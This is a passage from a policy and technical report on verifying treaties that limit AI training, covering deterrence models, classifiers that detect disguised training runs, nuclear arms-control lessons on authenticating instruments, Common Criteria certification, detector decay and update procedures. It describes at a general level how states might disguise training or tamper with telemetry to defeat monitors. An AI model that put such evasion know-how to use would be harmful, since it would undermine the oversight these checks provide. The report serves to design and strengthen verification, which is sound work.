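A verifier could use this result to set a classifier's threshold by starting from the detection probability it needs and reading off the corresponding false-alarm rate. On the estimated curve for diluted LoRA, 50% detection in a single window requires a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and 90% detection requires about 34%. A 34% rate would be too high for a treaty, so the verifier would have to pool results from many windows.

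Sometimes no false-alarm rate deters cheating. In one example from Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), *Inspection Games over Time*, the verifier can inspect in only one of two periods. The state loses 10 if caught cheating and 3 if falsely accused. If it would gain 4 from undetected cheating, any sufficiently high false-alarm rate deters it. If it would gain 6, only a middle range of rates does, because above that range false accusations make compliance too unattractive. If it would gain 12, no rate deters it.

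### The probability that counts

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training in their pooled test. By the formula, that detection rate would deter even a state whose gain was 90 times its loss. But the state can choose its disguise, so the verifier has to use the detection rate for the most effective one. The held-out rate for diluted LoRA, 43%, would deter only a state whose gain was less than three-quarters of its loss. The 6% rate for the best white-box disguise would deter almost no state.

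These rates are for single windows or recordings, while P in the formula is the chance of detection over the whole run. Suppose a disguise fails on 5% of days, independently, and every failure exposes the state. The verifier would catch a 30-day run 79% of the time, enough to deter gains of up to 3.7 times the loss from being caught. For a 60-day run, it would succeed 95% of the time, enough to deter gains of up to 21 times the loss.

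The state also acts on its own estimate of P, which may be much lower than the verifier's. After a hundred private trials, it may know that its disguise passes the classifier. It cannot run similar trials to learn whether a random schedule of checks will catch it or whether its own staff will report it. Scher and colleagues count whistleblowers as an added deterrent, partly because people working on a secret run may fear the danger themselves. If the classifier caught 43% of runs and informants independently exposed 30%, the combined probability of detection would be 60%, which would deter cheating for a gain of up to 1.5 times the loss from being caught.

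### If the prize is decisive

Nobody can measure d and b for an AI treaty. Avenhaus and Krieger say that in many applications analysts can estimate such payoffs only very roughly or not at all. A single probability goal for all states therefore rests on an unstated guess about what each state wants. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that the American statistician Carl Bennett accused IAEA administrators who tried to set such a goal of seeking "a technical solution of a political problem."

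For AI, the gain from undetected cheating may be very large. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models states that value their own capability minus a multiple of their rival's. In the model, each state keeps racing because defeat by a stronger rival is a more immediate danger than misaligned AI. Scher and Thiergart similarly note that the developer gets the benefits of cheating while everyone shares the risk. A government that thought the first superintelligence would settle the contest permanently might value undetected cheating at a thousand times the loss from being caught. The verifier would then need a detection probability above 99.9%, and neither published classifier comes close to that against a good disguise.

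A treaty can also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which agreement would least increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. It concludes that working verification would probably make an agreement more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. On this view, a classifier that can't prevent a covert run may still be worthwhile if it forces the state to keep the run small.

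*Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* argues that some states may not mind the cost of disguise. For those states, the cost drops out of the condition, and the threshold in the second row of the table rises from 72% back to 90%. The delay still helps the verifier, even if the state doesn't mind it.

### After detection

The formula assumes that a state incurs b whenever the verifier catches it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, another RAND study, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. His 1961 article "After Detection—What?" made this problem famous. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé doubted that world opinion would punish a cheat for long, because people soon forget. He also thought the injured state might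 put its other policies ahead of responding to the violation.

Let r be the chance that punishment follows detection, and suppose an unpunished state keeps its gain. The condition becomes P × r > d / (d + b). If d equals b and r is 60%, the verifier needs a detection probability above 83%. If d is nine times b, even perfect detection won't deter the state unless r exceeds 90%, so a better classifier won't deter it until the other parties are nearly certain to respond.

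Iklé also distinguished restoring the military balance from punishing the cheating state. If the injured state only restores the balance, the cheating state risks nothing, which Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even." In the formula, b is then zero, so only certain detection deters cheating. Iklé therefore wanted the injured state to go further by spending more on defence, even at the risk of a sharper arms race.

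Roberts thought the tools for responding to violations had improved by 2001. Treaties had set up bodies to handle violations, and an American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's position. But states that a violation doesn't threaten have little reason to punish it. This may be less of a problem in a treaty between two AI powers, because the injured party would be the other power. Allies had also often doubted American evidence, and this could be a bigger problem for a classifier, whose evidence is a statistical score that few governments could check for themselves. Proposals for verifying AI treaties often leave enforcement unresolved. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, covers detection but does not specify a response.

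### A model of an AI pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other waits scores 3.2, and the one that waits scores 0.6. If the verifier finds the breakout in time, the other country restarts and both race. Compared with pausing, cheating gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught, so the chance of timely detection must exceed 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%, to deter it.

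At that level of monitoring, a country that did break out would still succeed 68% of the time. The verifier would need about six times as much monitoring to reduce that chance to 10%.

Restoring the old situation is a real punishment in this model, contrary to Iklé's worry, because both countries prefer the pause to the race. A race lowers each country's payoff by 1.5, with 0.9 coming from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the expense of development. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them. The payoffs also have to reflect how the governments themselves see the outcomes. For a government that saw no risk of catastrophe, the same equations give a threshold of 70%.

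The leader's threat to restart also has to be believable. It is believable in the main example, where racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting is worth 0.6. In a bleaker version, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait than restart, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so in this version the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the main example's monitoring cost, the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

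Deterrence also gets harder as the pause goes on. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Its computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months. The verifier has to find a breakout within that time, so the monitoring needed for deterrence roughly doubles. By month 18.9, that monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and deterring it then would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the first follower.

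Gan's model doesn't include disguised training, but its equations allow a rough estimate of the effect. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so a disguise that cut throughput by 44%, within the range that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, would slow the follower's own research by 25%. That lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5 and reduces the monitoring needed by about 11%. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 31.8, so a classifier might help a treaty more by making monitoring cheaper than by slowing a state that cheats.

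## Testing and authenticating instruments both sides must trust

Deterrence depends on the verifier being able to trust the sensor's readings, because a state that can forge them doesn't need to disguise its workloads. The state also worries that a sensor inside its data centre might be spying on it. Engineers in nuclear arms control have worked on both problems since the 1960s.

### Authentication and certification

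An instrument has to pass two tests. In authentication, the verifier checks that the readings reflect what the instrument is measuring. In certification, the host, the inspected state, checks that the instrument won't release secrets. (Laboratories that issue certificates for security products use "certification" differently.) MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that either test is fairly easy alone but passing both is difficult.

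A verifier would ideally authenticate a warhead detector by looking at its raw data, but a warhead's radiation reveals details of its design. Engineers therefore enclose the detector in an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that releases only an agreed result. The barrier might show a green light if an object contains more than 2 kg of plutonium. This protects the host's secrets but also hides the data the verifier would need to check the result.

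The host and the verifier each also want to be the last to examine the instrument in private, because neither can rule out that the other would alter it during a later examination.

### Field Test 34

In 1967 the United States tested how well inspectors cope with a host that cheats. It had offered to transfer 60,000 kg of uranium-235 from weapons to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000 kg, and each side would have destroyed weapons to supply the uranium. The United States rehearsed the inspections in Field Test 34, held at four American plants. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), military officers played the inspectors and judged whether 72 objects were real weapons, of which 40 were real ones due for retirement and 32 were fakes. Some teams had more access than others.

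| What inspectors could use | Detection rate (fakes called fake) | False-alarm rate (real weapons called fake) | Classified items exposed in the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view, dimensions and weight | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| Also a look through access doors and a Geiger counter | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| Also neutron and gamma-ray instruments | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| Also X-ray images | 62% | 5% | 112 |

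With only an outside view, inspectors were more likely to doubt a real weapon than a fake one. They had been told to call an object real unless they had a reason to doubt it, and the organisers attributed some of the wrong calls to guessing. X-ray images nearly doubled the number of secrets exposed. The count of secrets is a worst case, because the organisers did not try to hide any. Even with the X-ray images, inspectors missed more than a third of the fakes. In a later paper exercise, five teams judged every object correctly once they had full information from its disassembly.

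The inspectors did much worse in the laboratory, where they measured uranium and plutonium samples on the host's equipment. The host cheated in 187 of 504 operations, and the inspectors caught seven of them. In one trick, technicians added iron to a sample, because iron looks like uranium in one chemical test, and altered another instrument to under-report the iron. The host also hid a sample in a mass spectrometer and could activate it remotely after the inspectors inserted their own.

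Four of the seven detections came from the host's mistakes. Three attempts were exposed when an altered instrument malfunctioned, and another when a technician who didn't know about the trick talked in front of the inspectors. Professional scientists were the last to repeat the uranium measurements, and they caught none of the 12 attempts against them. Each team's samples included a standard for comparison, but the host didn't cheat on the standard, so checking it could not expose the tricks.

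The tricks made uranium samples appear to contain about 2% more uranium-235 than they did, and specialists thought a host could reach 5% before skilled analysts noticed. If the Soviet Union had overstated its 40,000 kg by 5%, it would have withheld about 1,900 kg, enough for 76 weapons at the IAEA's figure of 25 kg each. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended analysing the material in a laboratory that the inspectors fully control. A verifier can't do the same with a training run, because the run has to happen on the state's own chips. The state could therefore tamper with telemetry that passes through its servers, much as a host could tamper with a sample in its own laboratory.

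### Later exercises

Later exercises seem to have tested mainly whether the two sides could work together. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to verify plutonium from weapons programmes without revealing its secret properties. Work on an instrument continued after the initiative ended, and in June 2009 Russian engineers demonstrated it to American observers at the weapons laboratory in Sarov. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how it worked.

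The instrument, AVNG, had a secret mode that showed only red and green lights and an open mode that also displayed the full measurements. Observers could check the open mode against plutonium samples of known composition. That check was useful only if the instrument measured the same way in both modes, so the designers split its functions between two computers. The measuring computer had no information about the type of object inside. The control computer had that information and controlled the display, but it could not send information to the measuring computer.

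The Americans sat in another part of the site and each afternoon watched a video of the morning's measurements. To confirm that the footage was fresh, they gave the Russians something unpredictable to film, such as an airline baggage tag, and asked the operators by telephone to wave at the camera. They also chose which sample came next. These checks tied the video to the right day and room, but on their own they could not have exposed a doctored computer. Thron and colleagues do not describe any test with staged cheating.

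Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007 to see whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament without learning how to build a bomb. They jointly designed an information barrier around a gamma-ray detector that showed its result as a red or green light. In their 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway as the nuclear-armed host and Britain as the inspector. A cobalt source stood in for plutonium.

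The two countries then joined the United States and Sweden for LETTERPRESS, held in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons store in England. The players practised checking warheads between their removal from the field and their delivery for dismantling. Smartt explains in *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* that they used stand-ins that would not spread weapons knowledge. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) lists three aims for the exercise: to give players experience, to show where new technology or changes by the host might help, and to develop procedures. None of these was to catch a cheating host. France and Germany ran the NuDiVe exercises in Jülich in 2019 and 2022, in which international inspectors followed a mock warhead through dismantling. These were also mainly trials of procedure.

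Such exercises can show that a procedure is workable. They provide little evidence of how often inspectors would catch cheating, since the scientists in Field Test 34 also completed their measurements smoothly.

### One copy to use and one to take apart

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure to give both sides confidence in the same instrument. The two sides design it together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The host examines every copy in private, but it doesn't know which ones the verifier will take apart. The verifier then picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle. The sides seal the remaining copies as spares and test the chosen one together on site before using it.

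Suppose the host has secretly altered k of N copies, and the verifier dismantles one. The cheat succeeds if the verifier uses an altered copy and dismantles a clean one, which has probability

(k / N) × (N − k) / (N − 1).

If the verifier dismantles one of ten copies, the host does best by altering five, which gives it a 28% chance of success and a 50% risk of exposure. If the verifier dismantles three, the host's best chance of success falls to 13%, with a 53% risk of exposure. These figures assume that dismantling a copy reveals any alteration and that nobody swaps the chosen copy before the inspection. Tamper-evident seals are meant to prevent such a swap.

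MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how it works in practice is not well understood. They consider only the case where both governments want the agreement to work, but a treaty that limits AI training also has to plan for a government that doesn't.

Joint design works best with simple hardware. Each side wants to be able to inspect every part fully, and the documentation should be complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. A random forest suits such hardware. With 400 trees and 20 yes-or-no comparisons per tree, the device would make 8,000 comparisons per window, which a very basic processor could handle. But every copy would contain the same forest, so a disguise that worked against one would work against them all, and the verifier wouldn't discover this by dismantling copies. Authentication shows that the device runs the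 agreed classifier, but a red team still has to test whether that classifier catches disguised training.

Test sources check the whole instrument at once. They are difficult to use with plutonium because the host owns the building and would probably know which standard was in the machine. MacArthur and colleagues suggest a generator that imitates a detector's signals, which would test everything except the detector. A workload verifier could test its current probe too, by clamping it around a test wire that carries a recorded signal. The verifier could also run known training jobs on the state's chips, but the state might recognise these, as the laboratory in Field Test 34 recognised the standard.

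### Chip telemetry or a probe the verifier owns

Rahman and Tajdari name three hardware guarantees that telemetry needs before a verifier can trust it.

| Guarantee | How it would work | What a state could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected read path | The monitor reads the chip's counters from a place the operator's software can't alter | Return invented readings |
| Signed telemetry | The hardware signs the readings with a built-in key and includes a fresh number to prevent reuse | Replay readings recorded during inference |
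| Secure start-up | The machine checks that the monitor's code and classifier are the agreed ones | Install a classifier that labels everything as inference |

Even with all three, a signature proves only which chip sent a reading. Hobbyists already alter the sensors that measure current on graphics cards so that the cards under-report their power draw and run past their limits. A signed reading from such a card would be false even though its signature was valid.

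The keys are a harder problem between rival states. The company that makes a chip might keep a copy of the chip's key, and American companies design most of the leading AI chips. If the United States were the inspected state, China would have to trust that no American company had helped its own government sign false readings. MIRI doubts that rivals would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own". O'Gara and colleagues say that chips may need protection against tampering by states, and that new hardware features take a long time to reach production.

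A verifier's own probe, like Gargiulo and Kulp's, needs no key and no cooperation from the chip. The verifier must still check that the cable feeds the right chip, that the chip has no other power supply, and that nobody has moved or replaced the probe. It can do this with seals, cameras and visits, which makes the probe easier to authenticate than telemetry.

The probe is harder for the host to certify. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study that worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A probe as fast as Gargiulo and Kulp's might reveal similar details, while telemetry logged once a second should reveal much less. A slower probe may be a good compromise, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy on honest recordings at a much lower sampling rate.

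The host also has to limit how much data leaves the site. Nine four-byte readings a second from each of 10,000 chips come to 31 GB a day. A malicious monitor that could reach the weights of a 671-billion-weight model and send them out in place of those readings would need about three weeks to steal them, at one byte per weight. If it could send only one yes-or-no label per chip every 30 seconds, or 3.6 MB a day, it would need about 500 years. But labels alone, like AVNG's lights, give the verifier nothing to recheck. The host could keep the raw readings and hand over only cryptographic fingerprints of them for later random checks, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for network traffic.

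### Designs that need no mutually trusted chip

Some recent proposals give up on building a chip that both sides trust. According to MIRI, nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build one and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A saboteur can plant a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any components, and even an electron microscope would probably miss it.

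In MIRI's design, each side instead relies on its own computers, and simple optical parts control which data they receive. A splitter, which can be as basic as two fused glass fibres, copies the light in a cable, and either side can inspect the splitter under a microscope. The verifier's device sends out only fingerprints of the data it records. The host receives a copy of the same light, recomputes the fingerprints and can check whether the device sent anything else.

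The verifier's device could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. To prevent this, the host receives the signal and retransmits it with its own equipment, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the content hasn't changed. Cankaya and colleagues address a related gap in ordinary network traffic, where some fields can contain any number and could hide a message. In their design, the two sides generate those numbers together. The researchers expect a small team of engineers to build a demonstration device in a few months.

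*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a barrier in which the host supplies the hardware that processes the secret measurements. The firmware, the program built into that hardware, comes separately.

A workload classifier could use MIRI's arrangement. The probe's digital output would go to two computers, one from each side, and both would run the agreed forest. A label would leave the building only if both computers produced it. If neither computer has been tampered with, the labels should always match, because a forest gives the same answer for the same input. But the host could block an alarm by making its own computer disagree, so the verifier would have to investigate mismatches as seriously as alarms. The verifier could also cause mismatches on purpose, each of which can carry one bit of secret information out of the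 building. MIRI suggests that the two sides agree beforehand how many mismatches to tolerate.

These designs still depend on physical security. MIRI wants continuous records of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, as well as random inspections of the optical parts. It expects governments and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. It describes its design as a draft that isn't ready for test attacks in a laboratory.

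When an instrument is ready, the test could be modelled on Field Test 34. The host team would be told to tamper with the instruments as well as disguise the workloads, whereas the red teams in the 2026 classifier studies only disguised workloads. Inspectors with different levels of access would try to tell hidden training runs from permitted jobs. The organisers would count missed training runs, false alarms and exposed secrets at each level, so that both governments could see how much secrecy they would have to give up for each gain in detection.

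## Certifying a classifier and keeping it certified

Even a full trial of this kind would test only one version of an instrument at one time. Two governments that write a classifier into a treaty would also want a formal verdict they can both cite, and rules for when it no longer holds. Computer security has procedures for each. Under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for judging the security of computer products, a developer submits a product with a list of its security claims. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a certification body issues a certificate.

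A workload classifier could earn such a certificate without anyone checking whether it catches disguised training. The developer could claim only that the monitor protects its readings and runs the agreed software, and the laboratory would test only those claims. Common Criteria evaluators already leave a similar gap by excluding weaknesses in the encryption algorithm itself from their vulnerability analysis. A treaty would therefore have to require the developer to claim that the classifier also detects disguised runs at a fixed false-alarm rate.

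### Points for effort

Evaluators act as attackers and look for ways to defeat the product. They then score the effort each successful attack took by adding up points for five factors, and call the total the attack potential.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for longer |
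| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The total decides which of five levels of certificate the product can hold.

| Total | Attack potential | Highest level the product can still hold |
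|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 5 |

A product fails if even one successful attack scores too low for the level the developer claimed. For example, a product claimed to meet level 5 fails if an evaluator breaks it with a 21-point attack.

The methodology's worked example is a terminal that asks for a code of four to six different digits. If the user picks four digits and avoids sequences such as 7654, there are 5,026 possible codes. The terminal allows about 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs 42 hours on average. A layman with no equipment could do this, and the attack scores 1, with no points added for access to the terminal. An evaluator who thought the attacker needed two days of access would add four points, for a total of 5. The terminal fails with either score, but a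 four-point difference can move a stronger product by a whole level.

### Scoring one disguise

Suppose machine learning experts find a new way to hide training from a certified classifier by mixing in inference. They test it with a current probe, which counts as specialised equipment. The table shows the scores for this hypothetical attack for three teams.

| Factor | Cloud customer who steals the classifier | State that received a confidential copy | State with a published classifier and a larger team |
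|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 (seven weeks) | 7 (seven weeks) | 2 (two weeks) |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 20 | 12 |

The customer has to steal a classifier that only a few people hold, and can test the disguise only on the cloud company's live monitor. The state has its own copy of the classifier and its own chips. In the last column, the state also hires more experts and finishes sooner. The extra experts add no points, because the score depends on how many fields of expertise an attack needs, not how many people work on it.

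The same disguise would let the classifier keep its level 5 certificate if the threat were a cloud customer, but would limit it to level 2 if the threat were a well-staffed state. Under a treaty, the score of 12 is the relevant one, because the methodology tells evaluators to use the lower-scoring combination when one factor can replace another, and a state can replace time with people.

### Why a state breaks the scale

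Three of the five factors add little to the score when the attacker is a state. Knowledge of the classifier adds only 3 points if the state receives it in confidence as a condition of the treaty, and nothing if the classifier is published. The window of opportunity adds nothing because the state rehearses on its own chips. Any state with data centres already has most of the equipment. A state also has plenty of the other two factors, time and expertise.

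The top of the scale is also too low for states. A disguise that took experts seven months to find would score at least 25, and the classifier could keep its level 5 certificate. Evaluators would record the disguise as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that only an attacker beyond "High" could exploit. A state is such an attacker and could start looking for a disguise years before it needed one.

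The evasion penalty may be a better unit, because a state can't remove it by hiring more people. The points measure the effort needed to find a disguise, and once a state has found one, it can use it at every site. The penalty applies to every run. A certificate might state that a red team with full access and 40 expert-weeks found no disguise that gave up less than 60% of throughput and still hid a run of 10²⁴ operations more than one time in ten. A government could then calculate that a 12-day run would take at least 30 days with any disguise the red team found that worked that often.

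The penalty also has weaknesses. It varies with the model being trained, so the certificate would have to list the models it covers. A state can offset the lost throughput with more chips. The measured penalty reflects only the best disguise the red team found, so a better one would immediately lower it.

The points still make sense for tampering with the instrument itself. To alter a sealed current probe, a state needs time alone with it, and inspectors can limit that time. Under the methodology, an attack counts as impossible if it needs more time than the attacker gets, for example if it takes two weeks and the owner changes the key every week. Weekly checks of the seals would have the same effect.

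### Criticisms of the scheme

The methodology itself describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and says that evaluators may need to adjust them for each technology. It also warns that the factors can substitute for one another, and that weaknesses which look hard to exploit separately may be easier to exploit together.

GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, lists further gaps. Attacks that spread from one device to many are catastrophic, but the ratings handle them poorly. Remote attacks now matter much more than physical ones, because most devices are connected. Evaluators have largely ignored attacks made of several parts, and it is unclear how to evaluate software on its own. Most of this applies to workload classifiers. One good disguise would work at every site, and a state could combine it with small changes to the readings.

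Certified products have also failed in practice. In 2017, researchers showed that certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated encryption keys that an attacker could work out. As a result, Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards.

The usual reply has been to write separate scales. The smart-card scale scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, which partly answers the complaint about spreading. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, provides a similar scale for larger devices. A treaty body could write its own scale for workload classifiers. Scoring the two kinds of work separately would show how much harder it is to find a disguise than to repeat a known one, which takes almost no skill.

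### How detectors age

A certificate applies to a classifier as the laboratory tested it, but chips, software and training methods keep changing. Malware researchers have measured how quickly a comparable detector goes out of date.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that the scores researchers reported for Android malware detectors, some as high as 0.99, were inflated, partly because researchers had mixed old and new apps at random before splitting them into training and test sets. Malware comes in families, so a detector tested this way has usually trained on relatives of the malware it has to recognise, including relatives that appeared later. In real use, it classifies only apps newer than its training data.

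In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested two detectors on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. Their measure, the F1 score, combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect detector scores 1. They first mixed apps from all the years at random. They then trained the detectors only on apps from 2014 and tested them on each later month without retraining.

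| Test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| All years mixed at random | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| First year after training | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second year | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third year | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth year | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Over time, the detectors got worse mainly by missing more malware. The share of their alarms that were real held steady for the first two years, so an operator who checked only the alarms would not have noticed the decline. Retuning recovered some of the loss. When Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on a set that was 95% malware, it caught 75% of malicious apps over the four years instead of 39%, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

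Kan and colleagues summarise decay with a measure they call area under time. If F(k) is the score in month k of N, it is

1/(N − 1) · Σ [F(k) + F(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1,

which is essentially the average score over the period. For Drebin over four years it is 0.50. That average includes a final quarter at 0.14. A state can choose when to cheat, so a treaty certificate should report the worst quarter as well. Short tests can mislead too. In the 2018 study a deep-learning detector seemed to age better than the others, but over four years DeepDrebin did no better than Drebin, which uses a much simpler method.

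Two of the rules in *TESSERACT* carry over directly to workload classifiers: every training example should be older than every test example, and the permitted and forbidden examples should come from the same period. If a verifier breaks the second rule by combining new recordings of inference at working sites with old laboratory recordings of disguised training, its classifier may learn to distinguish new software from old.

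Neither of the 2026 studies ran a time-ordered test. Rahman and Tajdari held out one chip model at a time, but when they held out the B200, the other eight included two consumer cards from the same Blackwell generation. With the recordings they already have, they could train on the older generations and test on all three Blackwell chips. Their rounds of attack are a rough substitute for the passage of time, because each classifier faced disguises invented after it was built. In every round, at least one of these disguises often evaded the classifier.

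Nobody knows how fast a workload classifier would decay. It may decay more slowly than an Android malware classifier, because thousands of people write Android malware and the arithmetic of training changes more slowly than apps do. But a new generation of chips changes every signal at once, and new training algorithms could make the reference set outdated just as suddenly.

### The EU's rules for certified products that change

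The EU's certification scheme, the EUCC, is based on Common Criteria and has rules for what happens after a certificate is issued. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* revised these rules in December 2025. The examples in the last column apply them to a workload classifier.

| What changes | What the EU rules require | Example for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The product or its surroundings, with no harm to the certified security | Minor change: the certification body adds a maintenance report and keeps the certificate | A corrected manual, or a replacement probe of the same model |
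| The product or its surroundings, in a way that may harm the certified security | Major change: the laboratory evaluates the product again | Retraining to catch a new disguise |
| Only the threats | Re-assessment: the certification body confirms, extends or withdraws the certificate, and may issue one with a different scope | Publication of a new training algorithm |

The Commission counts a fix for an exploitable weakness as a major change, and says that many minor changes can add up to one. Even a small bug fix can be major, because its effects are hard to predict. The same caution suits classifiers, since retraining can move the boundary between labels anywhere. A treaty should also treat new chips in the racks as a major change, even if nobody touches the classifier, because they alter everything it measures. The Commission's examples of minor changes, by contrast, include changes to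 a product's surroundings that leave the product itself alone. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) gives worked cases for ordinary products, and a treaty body would need its own.

In *Comments on Draft EUCC Implementing Act* (2025), Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, proposed defining a successful re-assessment as one that found no impact on the assurances in the certificate. The adopted paragraph sets out what follows from success or failure but omits that definition. Eurosmart also wanted evaluators to keep using the technical guides in force when an evaluation began. The final text largely matches this request, since new guides apply only to certifications that start after they take effect.

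That rule gives companies certainty, but it would be wrong for a treaty. If a new disguise became public halfway through an evaluation, the laboratory would have to test the classifier against it, or the certificate would be out of date the day it was issued.

### A procedure for updates

A treaty would need to settle in advance what prompts an update, how quickly each side must act and who approves the result. The deadlines below are only suggestions.

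| Trigger | First response | Who approves a lasting change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red team, defector or inspector finds a working disguise | More random inspections, then an emergency rule | A joint committee of both parties | 60 days |
| Someone publishes a new training method | The verifier records examples and tests the classifier on them | The joint committee, if the classifier fails | 30 days |
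| A site orders a new chip model | Inspectors run reference jobs on it | The joint committee | Before the chips enter service |
| False alarms rise at a site | Inspectors review the code behind them | The joint committee, for any loosening | Next scheduled update |
| The calendar | A full time-ordered test | The joint committee | Every six months |

Before approving a new version, the committee should rerun every disguise that the classifier has been trained to catch. Retraining can reopen old gaps, and a state that has kept its old disguises could find those gaps quickly. The test takes little compute. If the verifier ran 59 disguised runs from each of Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families, at five minutes of chip time each, it would need about 98 chip-hours, although disguises that spread over many chips would take more. If no run in a family evaded the classifier, the verifier could be 95%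 confident that the family's evasion rate was below 5%. The verifier would also rerun permitted work, including new jobs that sites have started since the last version. Rerunning old disguises only checks whether the update has made the classifier worse at catching them, so a red team should also attack the new version, as it did the first.

Emergencies need a faster route. Under the EU's definitions, a fix for a disguise that fools the classifier is a major change, and a full evaluation could take months, long enough for a state to finish a forbidden run. One compromise is to allow a separate rule alongside the certified classifier that can only raise extra alarms. Such a rule can't hide any training that the classifier already catches, so the verifier could install it without prior approval. It could lead to false accusations, but a treaty could limit these by letting the rule trigger requests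 for data but not site visits, and by making it expire after 60 days unless the committee approves it.

If a new version proves faulty, the committee may want to return to the old one. That restores weaknesses the state has had time to study, so a rollback should come with extra inspections until a corrected version is ready. The hardware also has to prevent a secret rollback. An old classifier's signature remains valid, so the start-up check should refuse any version older than the current one unless both parties have signed the rollback.

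### What an update gives away

Every update also lets the state test its archive of disguises against the old and new versions and see which ones the verifier has just learned to catch. If its own secret disguise still passes, the state knows that nobody has found it. If the new version catches the disguise while the state is using it in a run, the state can stop the run before the new version takes effect.

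The verifier can spoil this by scoring old recordings with the new version before releasing it. Telemetry from 10,000 chips comes to about 11 terabytes a year, which is easy to store. If the state holds the raw readings and the verifier holds their fingerprints, the verifier can demand the whole archive at every update so that the request reveals nothing. A run that passed last month could set off an alarm this month. The alarm might come too late to prevent the model from being trained, but a state considering a run would have to expect the classifier to improve after the run ended.

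The timing of an update is also a clue. If a patch appears a week after a state starts cheating, the state will suspect an informant. Updating on fixed dates avoids this but leaves known gaps open for longer, so a verifier with a secret source may prefer to quietly increase random inspections while waiting for the next scheduled update.

Updates also give a state a chance to poison the training data, as it might during calibration. The easiest way is to complain about false alarms on some unusual job, supply recordings of it, and ask the committee to retrain the classifier to permit it. The verifier should accept only recordings that its own inspectors made while reading the job's code. It should also train two versions of the classifier, with and without the new recordings, and compare how well each catches known disguises. If permitting one job lowers the detection rate for diluted LoRA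 by ten percentage points, the verifier should approve that job by its signature at that site and leave the shared classifier unchanged.

### How treaty bodies have changed technical rules

Treaty bodies usually work far more slowly than this procedure would require. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified process for technical changes to its annexes, which include the lists of controlled chemicals. After the Executive Council recommends a change, members have 90 days to object. A single objection sends the question to the full conference of members. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the members receive notice of it, so these two steps alone can take nine months.

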